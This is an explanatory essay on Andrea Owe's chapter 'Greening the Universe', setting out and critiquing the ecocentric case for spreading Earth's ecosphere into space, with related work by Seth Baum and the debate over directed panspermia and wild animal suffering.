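# Andrea Owe's "Greening the Universe" and the ecocentric case for space expansion

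## How space expansion became a question for environmental ethics, 2016 to 2021

*Greening the Universe* (2022) is a book chapter by the environmental philosopher Andrea Owe on why life from Earth should spread into space and what should go with it. Owe earned a degree in fine arts from The Hague and then, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an M.Phil. from the University of Oslo's Centre for Development and the Environment. Owe was an intern around 2018 at GCRI, a US research group that studies events that could badly and perhaps permanently damage civilization, and became a research associate there in early 2021. The chapter circulated in February 2022 and came out the next year in *Reclaiming Space*, an Oxford University Press collection. Its central claim is that the whole ecosphere should continue beyond Earth. The ecosphere is the planet's living and evolving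 system of organisms, ecosystems and nonliving surroundings, and humans are one part of it. Owe writes that the views are personal and not GCRI's.

Many environmentalists oppose settling space because they expect people to treat other worlds as they have treated this one. Owe agrees with much of their diagnosis but rejects their conclusion. Holding both positions depends on how one answers the older question of which things have value in themselves.

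### What counts for its own sake

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from its use to anyone. In *The Ethics of Outer Space*, Baum (2016) contrasts this with instrumental value, using medicine as an example. If human health has intrinsic value, medicine has instrumental value because it produces health. People who accept this distinction still disagree about what has intrinsic value, and three hypothetical versions of Mars illustrate the disagreement. The first is bare rock and dust, as Mars appears to be so far. The second has microbes under the surface, and the third has forests with animals living in them.

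Ontological anthropocentrism is the view that humans are separate from the rest of nature, and ethical anthropocentrism is the view that humans matter more just because they are human. Someone who holds a strong form of the ethical view finds no intrinsic value on any of the three planets until people arrive. To them, the microbes matter only because they are useful to science or could infect the crew, and the forests matter only for scenery and timber. A milder version holds that the forest animals matter in themselves, but less than people because they are not human.

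A sentience-based ethics values only things that can feel for their own sake. Bare Mars has no value of its own, and neither does the microbial Mars if microbes feel nothing. In the forests, the animals have value of their own, while the trees matter only as food and shelter. These conclusions depend on which things can feel, and Owe suspects that much of the natural world has sentience or something like it. Anyone who agreed would have to reconsider whether trees have value of their own.

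Biocentrism is the view that every living organism has intrinsic value, including each microbe, fern and beetle. It assigns this value only to individual organisms, so a forest has no intrinsic value beyond that of the organisms in it.

Ecocentrism is the view that ecosystems and the living Earth as a whole have intrinsic value, along with the beings within them. On a Mars with forests, an ecocentrist would value the species, the soil and water, and the dependence among them, so cutting down the last ten trees of a species would be worse than cutting down ten of a common one. Even a Mars with only microbes may hold a small ecosystem. A lifeless Mars is a harder case for ecocentrism because its rocks belong to no living system. Owe responds by placing the primary obligation with Earth's ecosphere. Where Earth's nature conflicts with extraterrestrial nature, Earth's comes first, with "special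 considerations" if the extraterrestrial nature includes life, though Owe doesn't specify what these are.

Cosmocentrists go furthest, holding that celestial bodies, or the universe itself, have intrinsic value even where nothing lives, so settlers could destroy something valuable just by building on a lifeless Mars. In *An Exploration of Environmental Values in Outer Space*, Lindquist (2022) defends the similar view that places like Mars have moral status even without life, and the philosopher Holmes Rolston had argued for preserving lifeless worlds as early as 1986. Defenders of nature can therefore disagree about planting a forest on a lifeless Mars, which most ecocentrists would consider a gain and a cosmocentrist might well consider a loss.

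### Baum's estimate of what space could hold

Seth Baum, GCRI's executive director, examined what several of these positions imply about settling space. Baum writes as a consequentialist, judging acts by how good their results are, and sets two tests. A colony must be better than whatever would have existed without it, and better than any other use of the same resources.

Most of the positions, including ecocentrism, pass the initial test easily. Baum notes that one human body carries a diverse community of microbes, so a single astronaut could increase ecosystem flourishing on a lifeless planet. The question is harder when a planet already has life. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell had proposed that settlers may go ahead if they do the native life no harm, and should go ahead if they can benefit it. Baum points out that this does not settle the cases where settlers cannot avoid harming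 it. An ecocentrist who is also a consequentialist would allow the harm wherever total flourishing rises, which on the microbial Mars could mean wiping out the microbes to make room for forests. Many ecocentrists would reject that conclusion, which comes more from adding up flourishing than from ecocentrism.

The case for scale rests on energy. Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's radiation. A Dyson swarm, a huge set of structures placed around a star to collect its light, would catch nearly all of it, and Baum puts the gain at roughly a billion times what Earth offers, or 10⁹. Swarms around a billion stars multiply this by another 10⁹, which gives 10¹⁸ times as much energy at any one time. Then there is duration. Earth will stay habitable for a few billion more years, while stars will go on shining for about 10¹⁴ years, some 10⁵ times as long. Altogether:

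10⁹ (one full star) × 10⁹ (a billion stars) × 10⁵ (longer lifetime) = 10²³

The result is rough. The longest-lived stars are red dwarfs, which are far fainter than the Sun, so nobody could collect Sun-strength light from a billion stars for that whole period. However, a billion stars is only a small fraction of the galaxy, and even if the total were several orders of magnitude smaller, the opportunity would still be far larger than anything on Earth.

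A more serious problem is that the value of ecosystems may not grow in proportion to the energy available. If pleasure is what counts, more energy can support more minds, and value grows roughly in step. But an ecocentrist who prizes diversity, as Owe does, has some reason to doubt that the ten-thousandth copy of a forest is worth as much as the original, and would want to know how much the new ecosystems differ from one another before multiplying by 10²³. Another figure in Baum's chapter may be more useful here. Astronomers estimated in 2013 that 22 percent of Sun-like stars have an Earth-like planet, which implies billions to tens of billions of potentially habitable worlds in the galaxy.

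Baum then turns to those who think nature would be better off without people. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which asks people to stop having children, holds that Earth's biosphere would then recover its health. Baum replies that this makes sense only if places beyond Earth have no intrinsic value. Humans are the only species that could carry ecosystems to other planets, or into habitats around other stars, and their extinction would prevent all of that future flourishing. This single-paragraph reply anticipates Owe's later case, but it assumes that a spacefaring civilization would take ecosystems along. If it took only people and machines, the reply would give ecocentrists no reason to oppose human extinction.

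Baum still did not recommend colonizing space now. Nobody can yet say what a cosmic civilization would cost, or whether it is possible at all. If it offered 10²³ times as much opportunity as reducing poverty but cost more than 10²³ times as much, the money would be better spent on reducing poverty. People today can keep the option open. Developing useful technology would help, but Baum's main priority is protecting civilization from nuclear war, pandemics, global warming and other threats, since only a civilization that survives can colonize space later. Baum cites an estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković that each century of delay forfeits 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes, but still judges that avoiding destruction probably matters more, while conceding that the comparison needs more work.

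Baum is not an ecocentrist. The chapter briefly argues that only subjective experience has intrinsic value, because only experience feels good to anyone. Ecosystems lack intrinsic value because they "cannot enjoy their own existence". Baum rejects favoritism toward humans and would count a chicken's pleasure equally with a person's of the same intensity and duration. But on this view, a forested Mars without animals would be worth no more in itself than a bare one. The ecocentric argument for space thus entered GCRI's work as a conditional argument, made by someone who did not accept its premise.

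### Why staying on Earth is not a permanent option

Three years later Baum and thirteen co-authors tried to put the study of the far future on a more orderly footing. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, define a long-term trajectory as the path civilization takes over the entire future in which it could exist. "Human" is generous here: it takes in any civilization that descends from today's people, including one run by robots. They distinguish four types:

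- **Status quo:** civilization stays broadly as it is.
- **Catastrophe:** one or more events do it serious harm, up to and including extinction.
- **Technological transformation:** a breakthrough, such as very advanced AI or the power to build things atom by atom, puts civilization on a different course.
- **Astronomical:** civilization spreads beyond its home planet.

The types can run into one another, since a breakthrough could end in catastrophe or make space travel cheap.

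The status quo cannot last, because the Sun is growing warmer and larger and will make Earth uninhabitable somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion years from now. That is too distant to be a reason to hurry on its own. Baum and colleagues put more weight on what is likely to end the status quo sooner. Major extinction events have happened often enough in Earth's history that another billion years of business as usual would be a remarkable feat, and technology is already changing society quickly.

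The authors are also not confident that survivors of a catastrophe would rebuild industry. It arose once, in Britain, perhaps through lucky circumstances, and people have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels. The authors tentatively give recovering industry and never recovering it comparable odds. If that is right, a catastrophe far short of extinction could permanently prevent space expansion rather than postpone it, which strengthens Baum's earlier advice to deal with the risk of catastrophe before founding space colonies.

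The results on urgency are mixed. The authors draw four simple curves of exponential growth, each with an early and a late start. Starting late lowers the long-run outcome in three of them. In the fourth, growth approaches a fixed maximum size, so both starts eventually lead to the same outcome.

Baum and colleagues leave the vertical axis of their trajectory graphs unlabeled so that readers with different ethics can use them. They also leave open whether the natural environment has intrinsic value or matters only for what it does for civilization. The answer, they note, changes how one judges a future in which civilization thrives while doing ever greater harm to nature. Animals raise the same difficulty in the present. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion farm animals in 2012, and Baum and colleagues allow that counting the suffering of such animals might make the total value of today's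 world negative.

Even so, they trace the path of civilization. An ecocentrist who borrows the scheme needs to add a curve for the ecosphere, which need not follow the one for civilization. A pandemic that killed every human would end civilization, but most ecosystems would survive, some of them better off for a while. In the long run the curves would meet again, because the warming Sun will destroy forests as well as cities, and without a technological civilization nothing large would escape Earth.

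### From human survival to the ecosphere

At Oslo, Owe was approaching the same problem from environmental philosophy. In *Environmental ethics in outer space*, an abstract for the 2018 European Planetary Science Congress, Owe set out a project subtitled "Long term sustainability of the human species". Owe gave three reasons for spreading Earth life, all presented as "from a human perspective": life's conatus (an old philosophical term for a thing's striving to persist), long-term survival, and the chance that life is exceptional in the cosmos.

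Owe held that any of this could work only if it was sustainable, an idea taken from a 2009 paper in which Jacob Haqq-Misra and Baum offered an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of other civilizations. They suggested, as Owe used the idea, that a civilization lasts only if it stays within the carrying capacity of its ecosystem, the load the system can bear without breaking down. Settlers who kept treating nature as a stock of supplies would probably not survive. To illustrate this, Owe cited an experiment with worms for Martian farming and asked how valuable a worm would be in the early days of a settlement. Owe's remedy was a "more ecocentric" self-understanding. At this stage, the ecocentrism was largely a means of keeping the settlers alive, though Owe also hoped it would guide conduct "for the benefit of all life and non-life".

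Owe wrote warily about settlement, describing future settlers as intruders, questioning whether "colonization" was a desirable word, and suggesting that the treatment of Earth should arguably come first. The project still examined the destination because companies such as SpaceX were pressing ahead and the critical questions had to be raised in time.

The subtitle of Owe's thesis, *Environmental Ethics in Outer Space* (2019), no longer mentioned the human species. It read "a macrostrategic space journey through cosmism, posthumanism and moral enhancement". Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices shape the very long run. Cosmism is a tradition of Russian origin that places humanity's future in the cosmos, and moral enhancement means deliberately making people morally better. These subjects interest people who think about the far future more than they interest most conservationists,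 and they are close to the work under way at GCRI.

The earlier abstract called for a healthy ecosystem because humans needed one to last in space. "Greening the Universe", from 2022, instead makes the ecosphere the primary object of moral concern. It gives humans a "unique instrumental role" as the only species able to carry the ecosphere further, although Owe still counts human flourishing as part of the aim. Owe now considered sustainability, the central demand of 2018, too modest a goal and wanted the future to be as good as it could be. The essay's attention to catastrophe and astronomical scale came from GCRI's earlier work, and GCRI lists Baum's 2016 chapter and the trajectories paper among those the essay extends. Owe was also less even-handed about life and non-life than the earlier phrase had been, still wanting to incorporate extraterrestrial nature where possible but putting Earth's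 living things ahead of a bare Mars if they needed the room.

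## What the essay argues, 2022 to 2023

The chapter makes two claims with confusingly similar names. The first, which Owe calls "an argument for ecocentric space expansion", is that if life from Earth spreads into space, the purpose should be to continue the whole ecosphere. The second, the "ecocentric argument for space expansion", is that anyone who values the ecosphere has reason to want expansion. A person can accept one without accepting the other. For example, an environmentalist might think that any settlers should take ecosystems with them and still hope that nobody leaves Earth.

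### Why the aim should be the ecosphere

Owe offers ecocentrism as a "viable strategic starting point" and doubts that people today can identify everything that will matter in the far future. The essay gives six reasons for starting there. Some are arguments that a skeptic could assess, and others describe Owe's own impressions of the world.

Two of Owe's points are mainly statements of belief. Owe finds every instance of life and evolution extraordinary, and believes that species and ecosystems, like single organisms, have interests, wellbeing and a drive to flourish. Owe also finds moral value in the diversity of living things. Owe doesn't give enough support for the belief about ecosystems. A starving wolf is plainly worse off, but it is harder to say what makes things go badly for a forest, as distinct from the creatures in it. Owe warns against judging the wellbeing of other entities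 by human experience, but doesn't explain how to judge it. Still, the underlying intuition is common. In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) observes that many people think there are reasons to prevent extinctions apart from a species' usefulness. Livermore names ecocentrism as one potential foundation for that thought, but others are possible, so people can share the intuition without accepting Owe's view.

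Owe argues that ecocentrism fits the findings of natural history, and is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that objective features of the world can ground moral truths. Biology counts heavily against ontological anthropocentrism, since humans are animals that live in ecosystems and obey the same physical laws as everything else. It gives less support to ecocentrism. Baum, for example, accepts the same biology but argued in 2016 that only experience has intrinsic value.

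Living things depend on one another so thoroughly that Owe finds it hard to pick out one kind of entity, or one property, as the only thing that holds value. But living things can also depend on something that has only instrumental value. A violinist depends on oxygen, and few people would conclude that oxygen matters for its own sake. Owe adds that the holistic view has always made intuitive sense and matches the experience of spending time in wild nature every day.

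Owe also gives a pragmatic reason for ecocentrism. Owe thinks humans and nonhumans would both be better off if people valued nature as a whole, and blames the failure to do so for much of the environmental crisis, for damage to people's characters, and for a loss of meaning. If this is right, people have a good reason to adopt ecocentrism, but that doesn't make it true. A philosopher who cared only about humans could recommend it on the same grounds.

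The last reason, which Owe calls the simplest, is that what happened on Earth is, as far as anyone knows, so unusual in the cosmos that people should value all of it instead of singling out a fraction. Rarity alone doesn't justify valuing something, since a particular arrangement of gravel may also be unique, but it gives people a reason to be careful with what they already think valuable.

Owe also argues from moral uncertainty and moral progress. Nobody can be sure which ethical theory is correct, and moral concern has widened before. More people take animals seriously than did a few decades ago, and Owe expects that concern for plants could be common sense in a century or two. Leaving out something that matters would then be a worse mistake than including something that doesn't. An outsider may find this the most persuasive part of the case, because it requires only some chance that ecocentrism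 is right. But it supports less than Owe wants, since it gives ecosystems some moral weight, whereas Owe gives the ecosphere the highest. A person who is uncertain should also consider views on which making new living worlds would be wrong.

Owe then considers futures in which only humans, or their successors, leave Earth. Owe treats the idea that people could survive apart from the rest of nature as ontological anthropocentrism, and the idea that they are entitled to conquer the universe as ethical anthropocentrism. Owe also argues that such a future would be bad for the settlers themselves. Living nature gives people meaning as well as food and air, so a life cut off from it would be lonely and risky. Owe asks how a future with one form of being could be better than a future with trillions.

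Lauren Holt, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, commented on a draft of Owe's chapter. In *Why shouldn't we cut the human-biosphere umbilical cord?* (2021), Holt considers whether civilizations advanced enough to flourish without the biosphere, on Earth or off it, should separate from it. Holt sets out the moral arguments for separation, then argues that it is inherently risky and would probably endanger a biosphere that has intrinsic value and functions independently. Holt concludes that separation is morally undesirable unless people do it to reduce their harm to the biosphere.

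Under that exception, Holt might accept a sealed colony living on synthetic food if it took pressure off Earth's forests, a prospect Owe would find bleak. Holt also wants people to preserve the independence of natural processes, while Owe thinks the time for an ethic of "leave nature alone" is over and calls for active aid, on Earth and beyond. An ecosystem that engineers design, build and maintain in orbit would continue the story of life, but it would depend on people for a long time.

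### Three reasons to expand

Owe gives three reasons for expanding into space and says they apply to everything that originated on Earth. A utilitarian who cared only about pleasure could use all three. Ecocentrism changes the purpose these reasons serve and what the ships should carry.

The essay's first argument concerns catastrophic risk. Life in several places is harder to destroy than life in one, provided that the same disaster can't reach them all. If a habitat on Earth and another on Mars each have a 10 percent chance of collapse over some period, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If whatever destroys one also destroys the other, the chance of losing both is still 10 percent, so the second habitat adds no safety. Most real cases would fall between these. For example, if there is a 4 percent chance of a disaster that destroys both,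 and the rest of each habitat's risk is independent, the chance of losing both is about 4.4 percent. Owe's example of a bad backup is a Mars habitat that relies on provisions from Earth.

If the risks to each habitat were fully independent, a third habitat would reduce the risk of total loss to 0.1 percent, and a sixth would reduce it to one in a million. A few self-sufficient habitats would therefore provide most of the available safety, so risk alone is a reason to create a few living worlds but not to fill the universe with them. The backups also wouldn't lower Earth's own 10 percent risk, and losing the Amazon would still be a loss to an ecocentrist even if life survived on Mars.

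Owe therefore puts the risks on Earth first, especially the human-made ones, which are currently the most pressing. If this generation fails to deal with climate change and the destruction of the living world, much of what was worth taking to space could be gone before anyone is ready to take it. Civilization might also lose the ability to reach space, or settlers might carry the causes of the environmental crisis with them, which would make the risks on the two planets in the example correlated again. Owe still doubts that life confined to Earth could ever reach a lasting state of zero risk, even before the warming Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

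The second reason is equality across space and time, the principle that a thing of moral value has the same value wherever and whenever it exists. Owe and Baum had defended equality across time in their 2021 paper *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of a person who lives in either the year 2021 or the year 22021. They appealed to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own position. Someone who didn't know which period they would live in would think that valuing every period equally was the only fair choice. Since space could hold far more life than Earth, for far longer, Owe concludes that most of the opportunity to do good is in space.

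Equality alone doesn't justify expansion. It implies that a forest in the year 22021 will matter as much as a similar forest today if it exists, but not that anyone should create it. The veil of ignorance has the same limit, because the person behind it will live at some time and is only unsure when. Owe also needs the premise that people should create valuable things as well as protect them. Owe accepts this premise, and writes throughout of protecting and promoting, but many philosophers reject it for creating people and could reject it for creating forests.

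Owe's strongest criticism of fellow environmentalists depends on the same premise. Owe writes that if life from Earth could continue into the far future, refusing to pursue that possibility is "deeply anti-environmental, and deeply anthropocentric". Owe argues that refusing would condemn all future life for what a few generations of one species did, and would shut out future beings who might be more moral than people are now. The criticism is fair to someone who wants humanity confined to Earth as a punishment, since that person lets human guilt decide the fate of every other species. It is less fair to someone who objects that settlers would damage other worlds, or who sees no duty to create new life, because neither objection depends on believing that humans are special.

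The third reason is the difference between sustainability and optimization. In the 2021 paper, Owe and Baum define sustainability as enabling something to continue in at least some minimal form, and optimization as making it the best it can be. They apply this distinction to the standard in the influential 1987 Brundtland Report on sustainable development, that people today should not compromise future generations' ability to meet their needs. A society that lived forever on only basic food, clothing and shelter would meet that standard. Owe and Baum think settling for such a society would arguably waste a huge opportunity.

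For now, both sustainability and optimization mainly require keeping civilization intact. In the long run, sustaining life from Earth requires only a little space settlement over very long periods, while optimization requires people to expand sooner and on a larger scale. If the aim is only to sustain life, people who value humans alone and people who value ecosystems can support the same modest program, because both would lose everything without settlement. They can postpone agreeing on what is valuable until the aim becomes to fill space with it. Owe's first claim therefore matters much more if one accepts optimization.

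It also explains why Owe isn't content with directed panspermia, the deliberate sending of microbes to lifeless worlds so that life may evolve there. That might sustain life quite cheaply, but Owe associates it with an ethic that places intrinsic value in life alone. Owe wants a diversity of life to flourish, which takes large, complex and resilient environments. Microbes sent to a barren planet would also have to start evolving again. Quoting Holt's 2019 article *Why the 'post-natural' age could be strange and beautiful*, Owe describes the ecosphere as a "billions of years stress-tested form of adaptive complexity" and considers it a much better starting point than a few organisms adapting to bare rock.

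In its summary of the chapter, GCRI says the familiar argument about catastrophic risk applies to ecocentrists only if they accept two principles, equality and optimization. That seems right for the larger version of the argument, but an ecocentrist who accepted neither principle could still want a backup.

### A universe of "weird and beautiful Earths"

Owe considers two ways to house the ecosphere beyond Earth. One is to terraform a planet or moon, changing it so that Earth life can live there, while leaving billions of others as they are. The other is to build Earth-like environments from scratch. Owe suggests that building could require less adaptation from organisms, disrupt existing planets less, and perhaps cost less. A built habitat could also move out of danger, which would help keep its risks separate from those of its neighbors.

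Whatever the habitat, the organisms in it can't be a random collection. Owe thinks a symbiotic system must meet the needs of all its parties roughly equally, because extreme inequity makes the whole unsustainable. This rules out heavily favoring humans or any other part of the system. Humans and some other social animals also experience inequity as unjust and may respond with unrest. The requirement is a sensible warning against sending a ship full of people and wheat, but it is vague about which organisms to bring, because Owe doesn't say how to compare the needs of a person with those of soil bacteria.

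The living things might not stay recognizable for long. Owe expects hybrids of biology and technology, and allows that technological design may merge with natural evolution or even replace it. The essay does not aim to keep the ecosphere in its present state, since nature has no status quo. Owe concedes in a note that such a future could also bring "utter horror".

Humans would be stewards of all this. Each new world would be distinct and, in Owe's view, as extraordinary as Earth, but all would belong to the story of life that began there. Owe's practical suggestions are modest compared with this vision. They are to start educational programs in "Earth design" and build comprehensive collections of seeds, microorganisms and DNA.

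### Whether more Earths mean more value

Owe reasons that if the ecosphere and its story are of the utmost value, then many diverse and flourishing ecospheres are of even greater value. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a single ecosphere could continue the story, and adding more ecospheres wouldn't by itself make the story longer.

Philosophers who write about human extinction are similarly divided. According to Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, some stress the value of adding more flourishing lives, while others want to conserve humanity as a valuable thing that already exists. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts maximizing the number of happy lives with sustaining humanity for its "final value", its value as an end. Applied to the ecosphere, the conserving view calls for life from Earth to last, but not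 necessarily to multiply. The philosopher G. A. Cohen went further. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, explains that on Cohen's view people should keep some existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something more valuable, so an ecocentrist who agreed might refuse to replace this Earth even with several better ones.

Even those who want more value may not get much of it from copies. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) that near-duplicates add less and less value, and that the total any one type can add has an upper limit. The theory is about welfare, but the argument for it also uses examples from art and species, such as the first *David* having more value than any replica. If each copy of a living world is worth half as much as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so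 on, which never reaches 2. A billion identical Earths would then be worth less than two different ones, while a billion very different Earths could be worth close to a billion times as much as one.

Owe's best reply is that the new worlds would not be copies, because life on each would evolve under its own conditions, as it does on separate islands. The strength of this reply depends on how much diversity is worth, a question Baum and Owe took up after the chapter came out.

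Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, start from a standard three-part definition of diversity: how many types a group contains, how evenly its members are spread among them, and how different the types are. They then imagine that the universe is about to end and only the contents of one space capsule will survive. They would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. To remove any sentimental link to human history, they repeat the test with three unknown objects, a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", and still prefer one of each, even if the selection is random. They conclude that diversity has some intrinsic value even where nobody will ever experience it, a broader view than Baum took in 2016. They tentatively make an exception for terrible things, such as different kinds of excruciating pain.

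Next they imagine a box that maximizes the diversity of whatever anyone puts in it and changes nothing else. They are somewhat drawn to a moderate amount of diversity, but suspect that this comes from taste and from the difficulty of picturing very complex systems, and they lean toward thinking that more diversity is better. But they don't want every item to be different. With 100 items, they would choose about 80 to 90 types, so that some types were more common than others and the group had a richer pattern. This preference fits a universe of varied Earths quite well.

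The last thought experiment is less helpful to Owe. A genie offers to rearrange the cosmos in the morally best way. If some arrangement of matter produces the most value in a given space, the genie might repeat it everywhere. Baum and Owe note that this could happen under utilitarianism, and also under ecocentrism if what counts is ecosystem flourishing. Forms of ecocentrism that count biodiversity might avoid it. They disagree about how much flourishing to give up for diversity. One would use diversity only to break ties, and the other would give it a small weight. Both regard it as a weak value compared with others, which is awkward for Owe because her vision relies on diversity to make a billionth Earth worth having.

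An ecocentrist can answer that diversity isn't a separate ingredient, since holistic environmental philosophers, as Baum and Owe point out, treat biodiversity as one aspect of something larger, such as the richness of ecological systems or the continuing story of life. On that view, a cosmos of identical forests would be poorer as an ecological system, not just less varied. This is probably the best defense open to Owe, though it goes beyond what the chapter says. Another objection comes from the forum post *The reified referent*, written in response to MacAskill, which argues that a pattern that possibly no one ever experiences can't have intrinsic value. This will persuade readers who think that only experience has intrinsic value, but not an ecocentrist, who already accepts that things can matter when nobody feels them. Baum and Owe's capsule test also supports that ecocentric view.

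Adding up value within a living world is difficult too. Owe argues that if many elements of the ecosphere have intrinsic value, their future potential accumulates. But the philosopher G. E. Moore warned in 1903 that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) gives the example of an ugly patch of color that makes a painting more beautiful. Similarly, a fire that kills thousands of young trees can benefit an ecosystem as a whole by preserving its grassland. Someone who only added up the organisms might put out every fire, and someone who kept adding new species for their own sake could wreck the system that supports them all.

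Adding up value across worlds is easier to defend. Planets around different stars barely affect each other, so an ecocentrist could judge each planet as a whole and then add up their values. But Owe also treats all the worlds as parts of a single story. If that story is what has the highest value, Moore's warning applies to it too, and a thousandth planet may add little or a great deal to its value.

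Owe also provides no measure for this optimization. Owe puts the ecosphere and its story at the highest level of value and allows that the wellbeing of individual organisms has value too, but doesn't explain how to weigh the levels against each other. For example, 100 lush worlds that closely resemble one another would contain more living things than 60 very different worlds, some of them sparse, but the 60 would have more variety. "The best it can be" is not specific enough to determine which set to build.

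Some options can be compared without a measure of value because one is better on every count. Owe lists beauty, knowledge, diversity, subjective experience, creativity, love and life among the values in Earth's story, and a planet with working ecosystems probably does better on each of these than a planet with seeded microbes. That is enough to support Owe's preference for whole ecosystems over seeding, but not to determine whether the 100 worlds are better than the 60, or how much extra risk is worth taking to start sooner.

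## The dispute over creating new living worlds, 2022 to 2026

Few people have responded directly to Owe's chapter in print. The Space Review's notice of the collection doesn't discuss the chapter. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unsigned manuscript from late 2025, comes closest to a reply. It lists Owe among the advocates of giving other worlds a biosphere and among people who credit ecosystems with a value that might offset suffering, but it doesn't examine Owe's reasons in detail. Most of the wider debate concerns directed panspermia, which isn't what Owe wants, but it still bears on the chapter because a universe full of new Earths would contain many new wild animals.

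### How new worlds could multiply suffering

Wild animal suffering is the harm that hunger, disease, predation and early death cause to wild animals. The essayist Brian Tomasik raised it early on as a problem for Michael Mautner's "panbiotic ethics", whose goal is to spread as much life as possible through the galaxy.

The objection begins with how most animals reproduce. In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, the philosopher Oskari Sivula (2022) notes that a trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000. Suppose a frog lays 6,000 eggs in its life and the population holds steady, so that on average two of the young live to breed. If one egg in ten develops into an animal that can feel, 598 of those 600 animals die young, mostly from hunger, disease or predators.

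A new biosphere would probably repeat this pattern. O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, traces the suffering to structural features of natural selection, which would operate on a seeded planet as they do here. A million such planets would then contain about a million times as much suffering. Nobody could stop the process, since microbes established around another star would keep evolving whatever people on Earth later decided.

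O'Brien concludes that a mission would probably do more harm than good if sentient animals evolved from it. O'Brien also argues, without adding up pleasure and pain, that anyone who creates a sentient being takes on duties to it, including giving it a reasonable chance of flourishing. Parents can try to do this for a child, but the senders of a probe could do nothing for animals that evolved long after the senders had died.

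O'Brien's article was online by July 2021, and Sivula's appeared two weeks before the version of Owe's chapter dated 17 February 2022, so neither was a reply to Owe. Sivula begins with the case for seeding, which is that life could last far longer around other stars than on Earth, is valuable in itself, and may be rare, and that humanity might perish before spreading it. To support the claim that life is valuable in itself, Sivula adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley. The last person alive knows that every other living thing will soon die painlessly and could save some of them with a fair amount of effort, but chooses not to. Sivula thinks most people would call this wrong, although no human is left to lose anything by it.

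Sivula also argues from moral uncertainty. Extra life might always add value, or add less and less, or add nothing. Seeding adds value on the first two views and only wastes resources on the third. But this reasoning fails if some reasonable view counts new life as a loss, and the suffering objection provides one. Sivula accepts that seeding could be extremely good or extremely bad, and advises people to abstain until they know more about whether suffering prevails in nature and whether they could avoid spreading it. In the dissertation *Essays in space ethics*, Sivula (2025) still recommends caution, but allows that people might seed planets to conserve something valuable as well as to create more of it. The suffering objection therefore also applies to someone who wants life to last but not to multiply.

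Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, call for a temporary moratorium on seeding, at least until people can predict the long-term results. They cite factual and ethical uncertainty, the difficulty of undoing seeding, and the lack of global coordination. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg explains that one of them leans toward biocentrism and the other toward welfarism, the view that what matters is how well beings fare. Sandberg also expects that small nations or wealthy individuals will soon be able to afford a launch, so a single enthusiast could make the decision for everyone.

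Caleb Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), extends the worry to other kinds of expansion. Peppiatt's rule is that people shouldn't do something now if it is effectively irreversible, carries a real risk of catastrophe that they can't reliably prevent, and can wait without losing comparable benefits. Peppiatt thinks this rules out directed panspermia and founding self-sufficient, autonomous colonies. But Peppiatt has since said that the argument leaves room for settlement within the Solar System, which may be easier to govern. Owe's early habitats might qualify.

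The claim that people can safely wait is the most doubtful part of this. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, reports Soryl and Sandberg's calculation that three galaxies, containing about a billion potentially habitable planets in total, move out of reach each year as the universe expands. At that rate, a century's delay would forfeit only 300 galaxies, less than a millionth of the total if a billion are within reach. Extinction matters far more. Sivula cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity won't survive the next century. If that is right, a century's delay carries roughly the same chance of losing the opportunity altogether. People could reduce the danger first, as Owe recommends, but they can't assume they will always be able to expand.

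### An argument that needs fewer assumptions

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* appears to be unpublished. Its author is probably Jim Buhler. He has mentioned on the Effective Altruism Forum a draft paper whose fifth section makes the same argument as the manuscript's fifth section.

Earlier critics argued that wild nature contains more suffering than pleasure and that this balance decides the matter. The manuscript's author wants to persuade people who doubt one or both of those claims, so concludes only that creating wild ecosystems elsewhere wouldn't be in the interest of the animals that would live in them, and that this is a reason not to do it. The author leaves open whether benefits to humans could outweigh that reason, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they could.

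A common retort is that anyone who finds nature too cruel to copy should also want to wipe out existing wild animals. The author calls this the logger argument, after the "logic of the logger", the philosophers Tyler John and Jeff Sebo's phrase for destroying habitats for the animals' own good. The author replies that it is wrong to conceive a child one intends to abandon, but nobody concludes that it is right to kill orphans. Most animals try to stay alive, so killing them goes against what they want, while declining to create an animal does not. This answer seems sufficient.

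Another reply is that the new animals would feel more pleasure than suffering. The author thinks that even if this is true, the standard is too low. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, the inhabitants' happiness depends on the endless misery of one child. Pleasure far exceeds suffering there, but many readers would refuse to found such a city. The standard is also vague. One person may think a turtle's pleasure in eating makes up for the early deaths of most of its siblings, while another may think no amount of pleasure makes up for burning alive in a wildfire. The author adds that nobody has good evidence that pleasure does outweigh suffering.

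The discussion of values other than welfare is the part most relevant to Owe, but it contains little about ecosystems. The author uses the example of the "meaning" that a wild animal's life might have, and objects that nobody knows how to measure meaning, least of all on the same scale as agony. The author also finds it presumptuous and lacking in compassion to declare on others' behalf that they ought to live for the sake of something that makes no difference to how their lives feel. The author holds that the same objections apply to any other such value.

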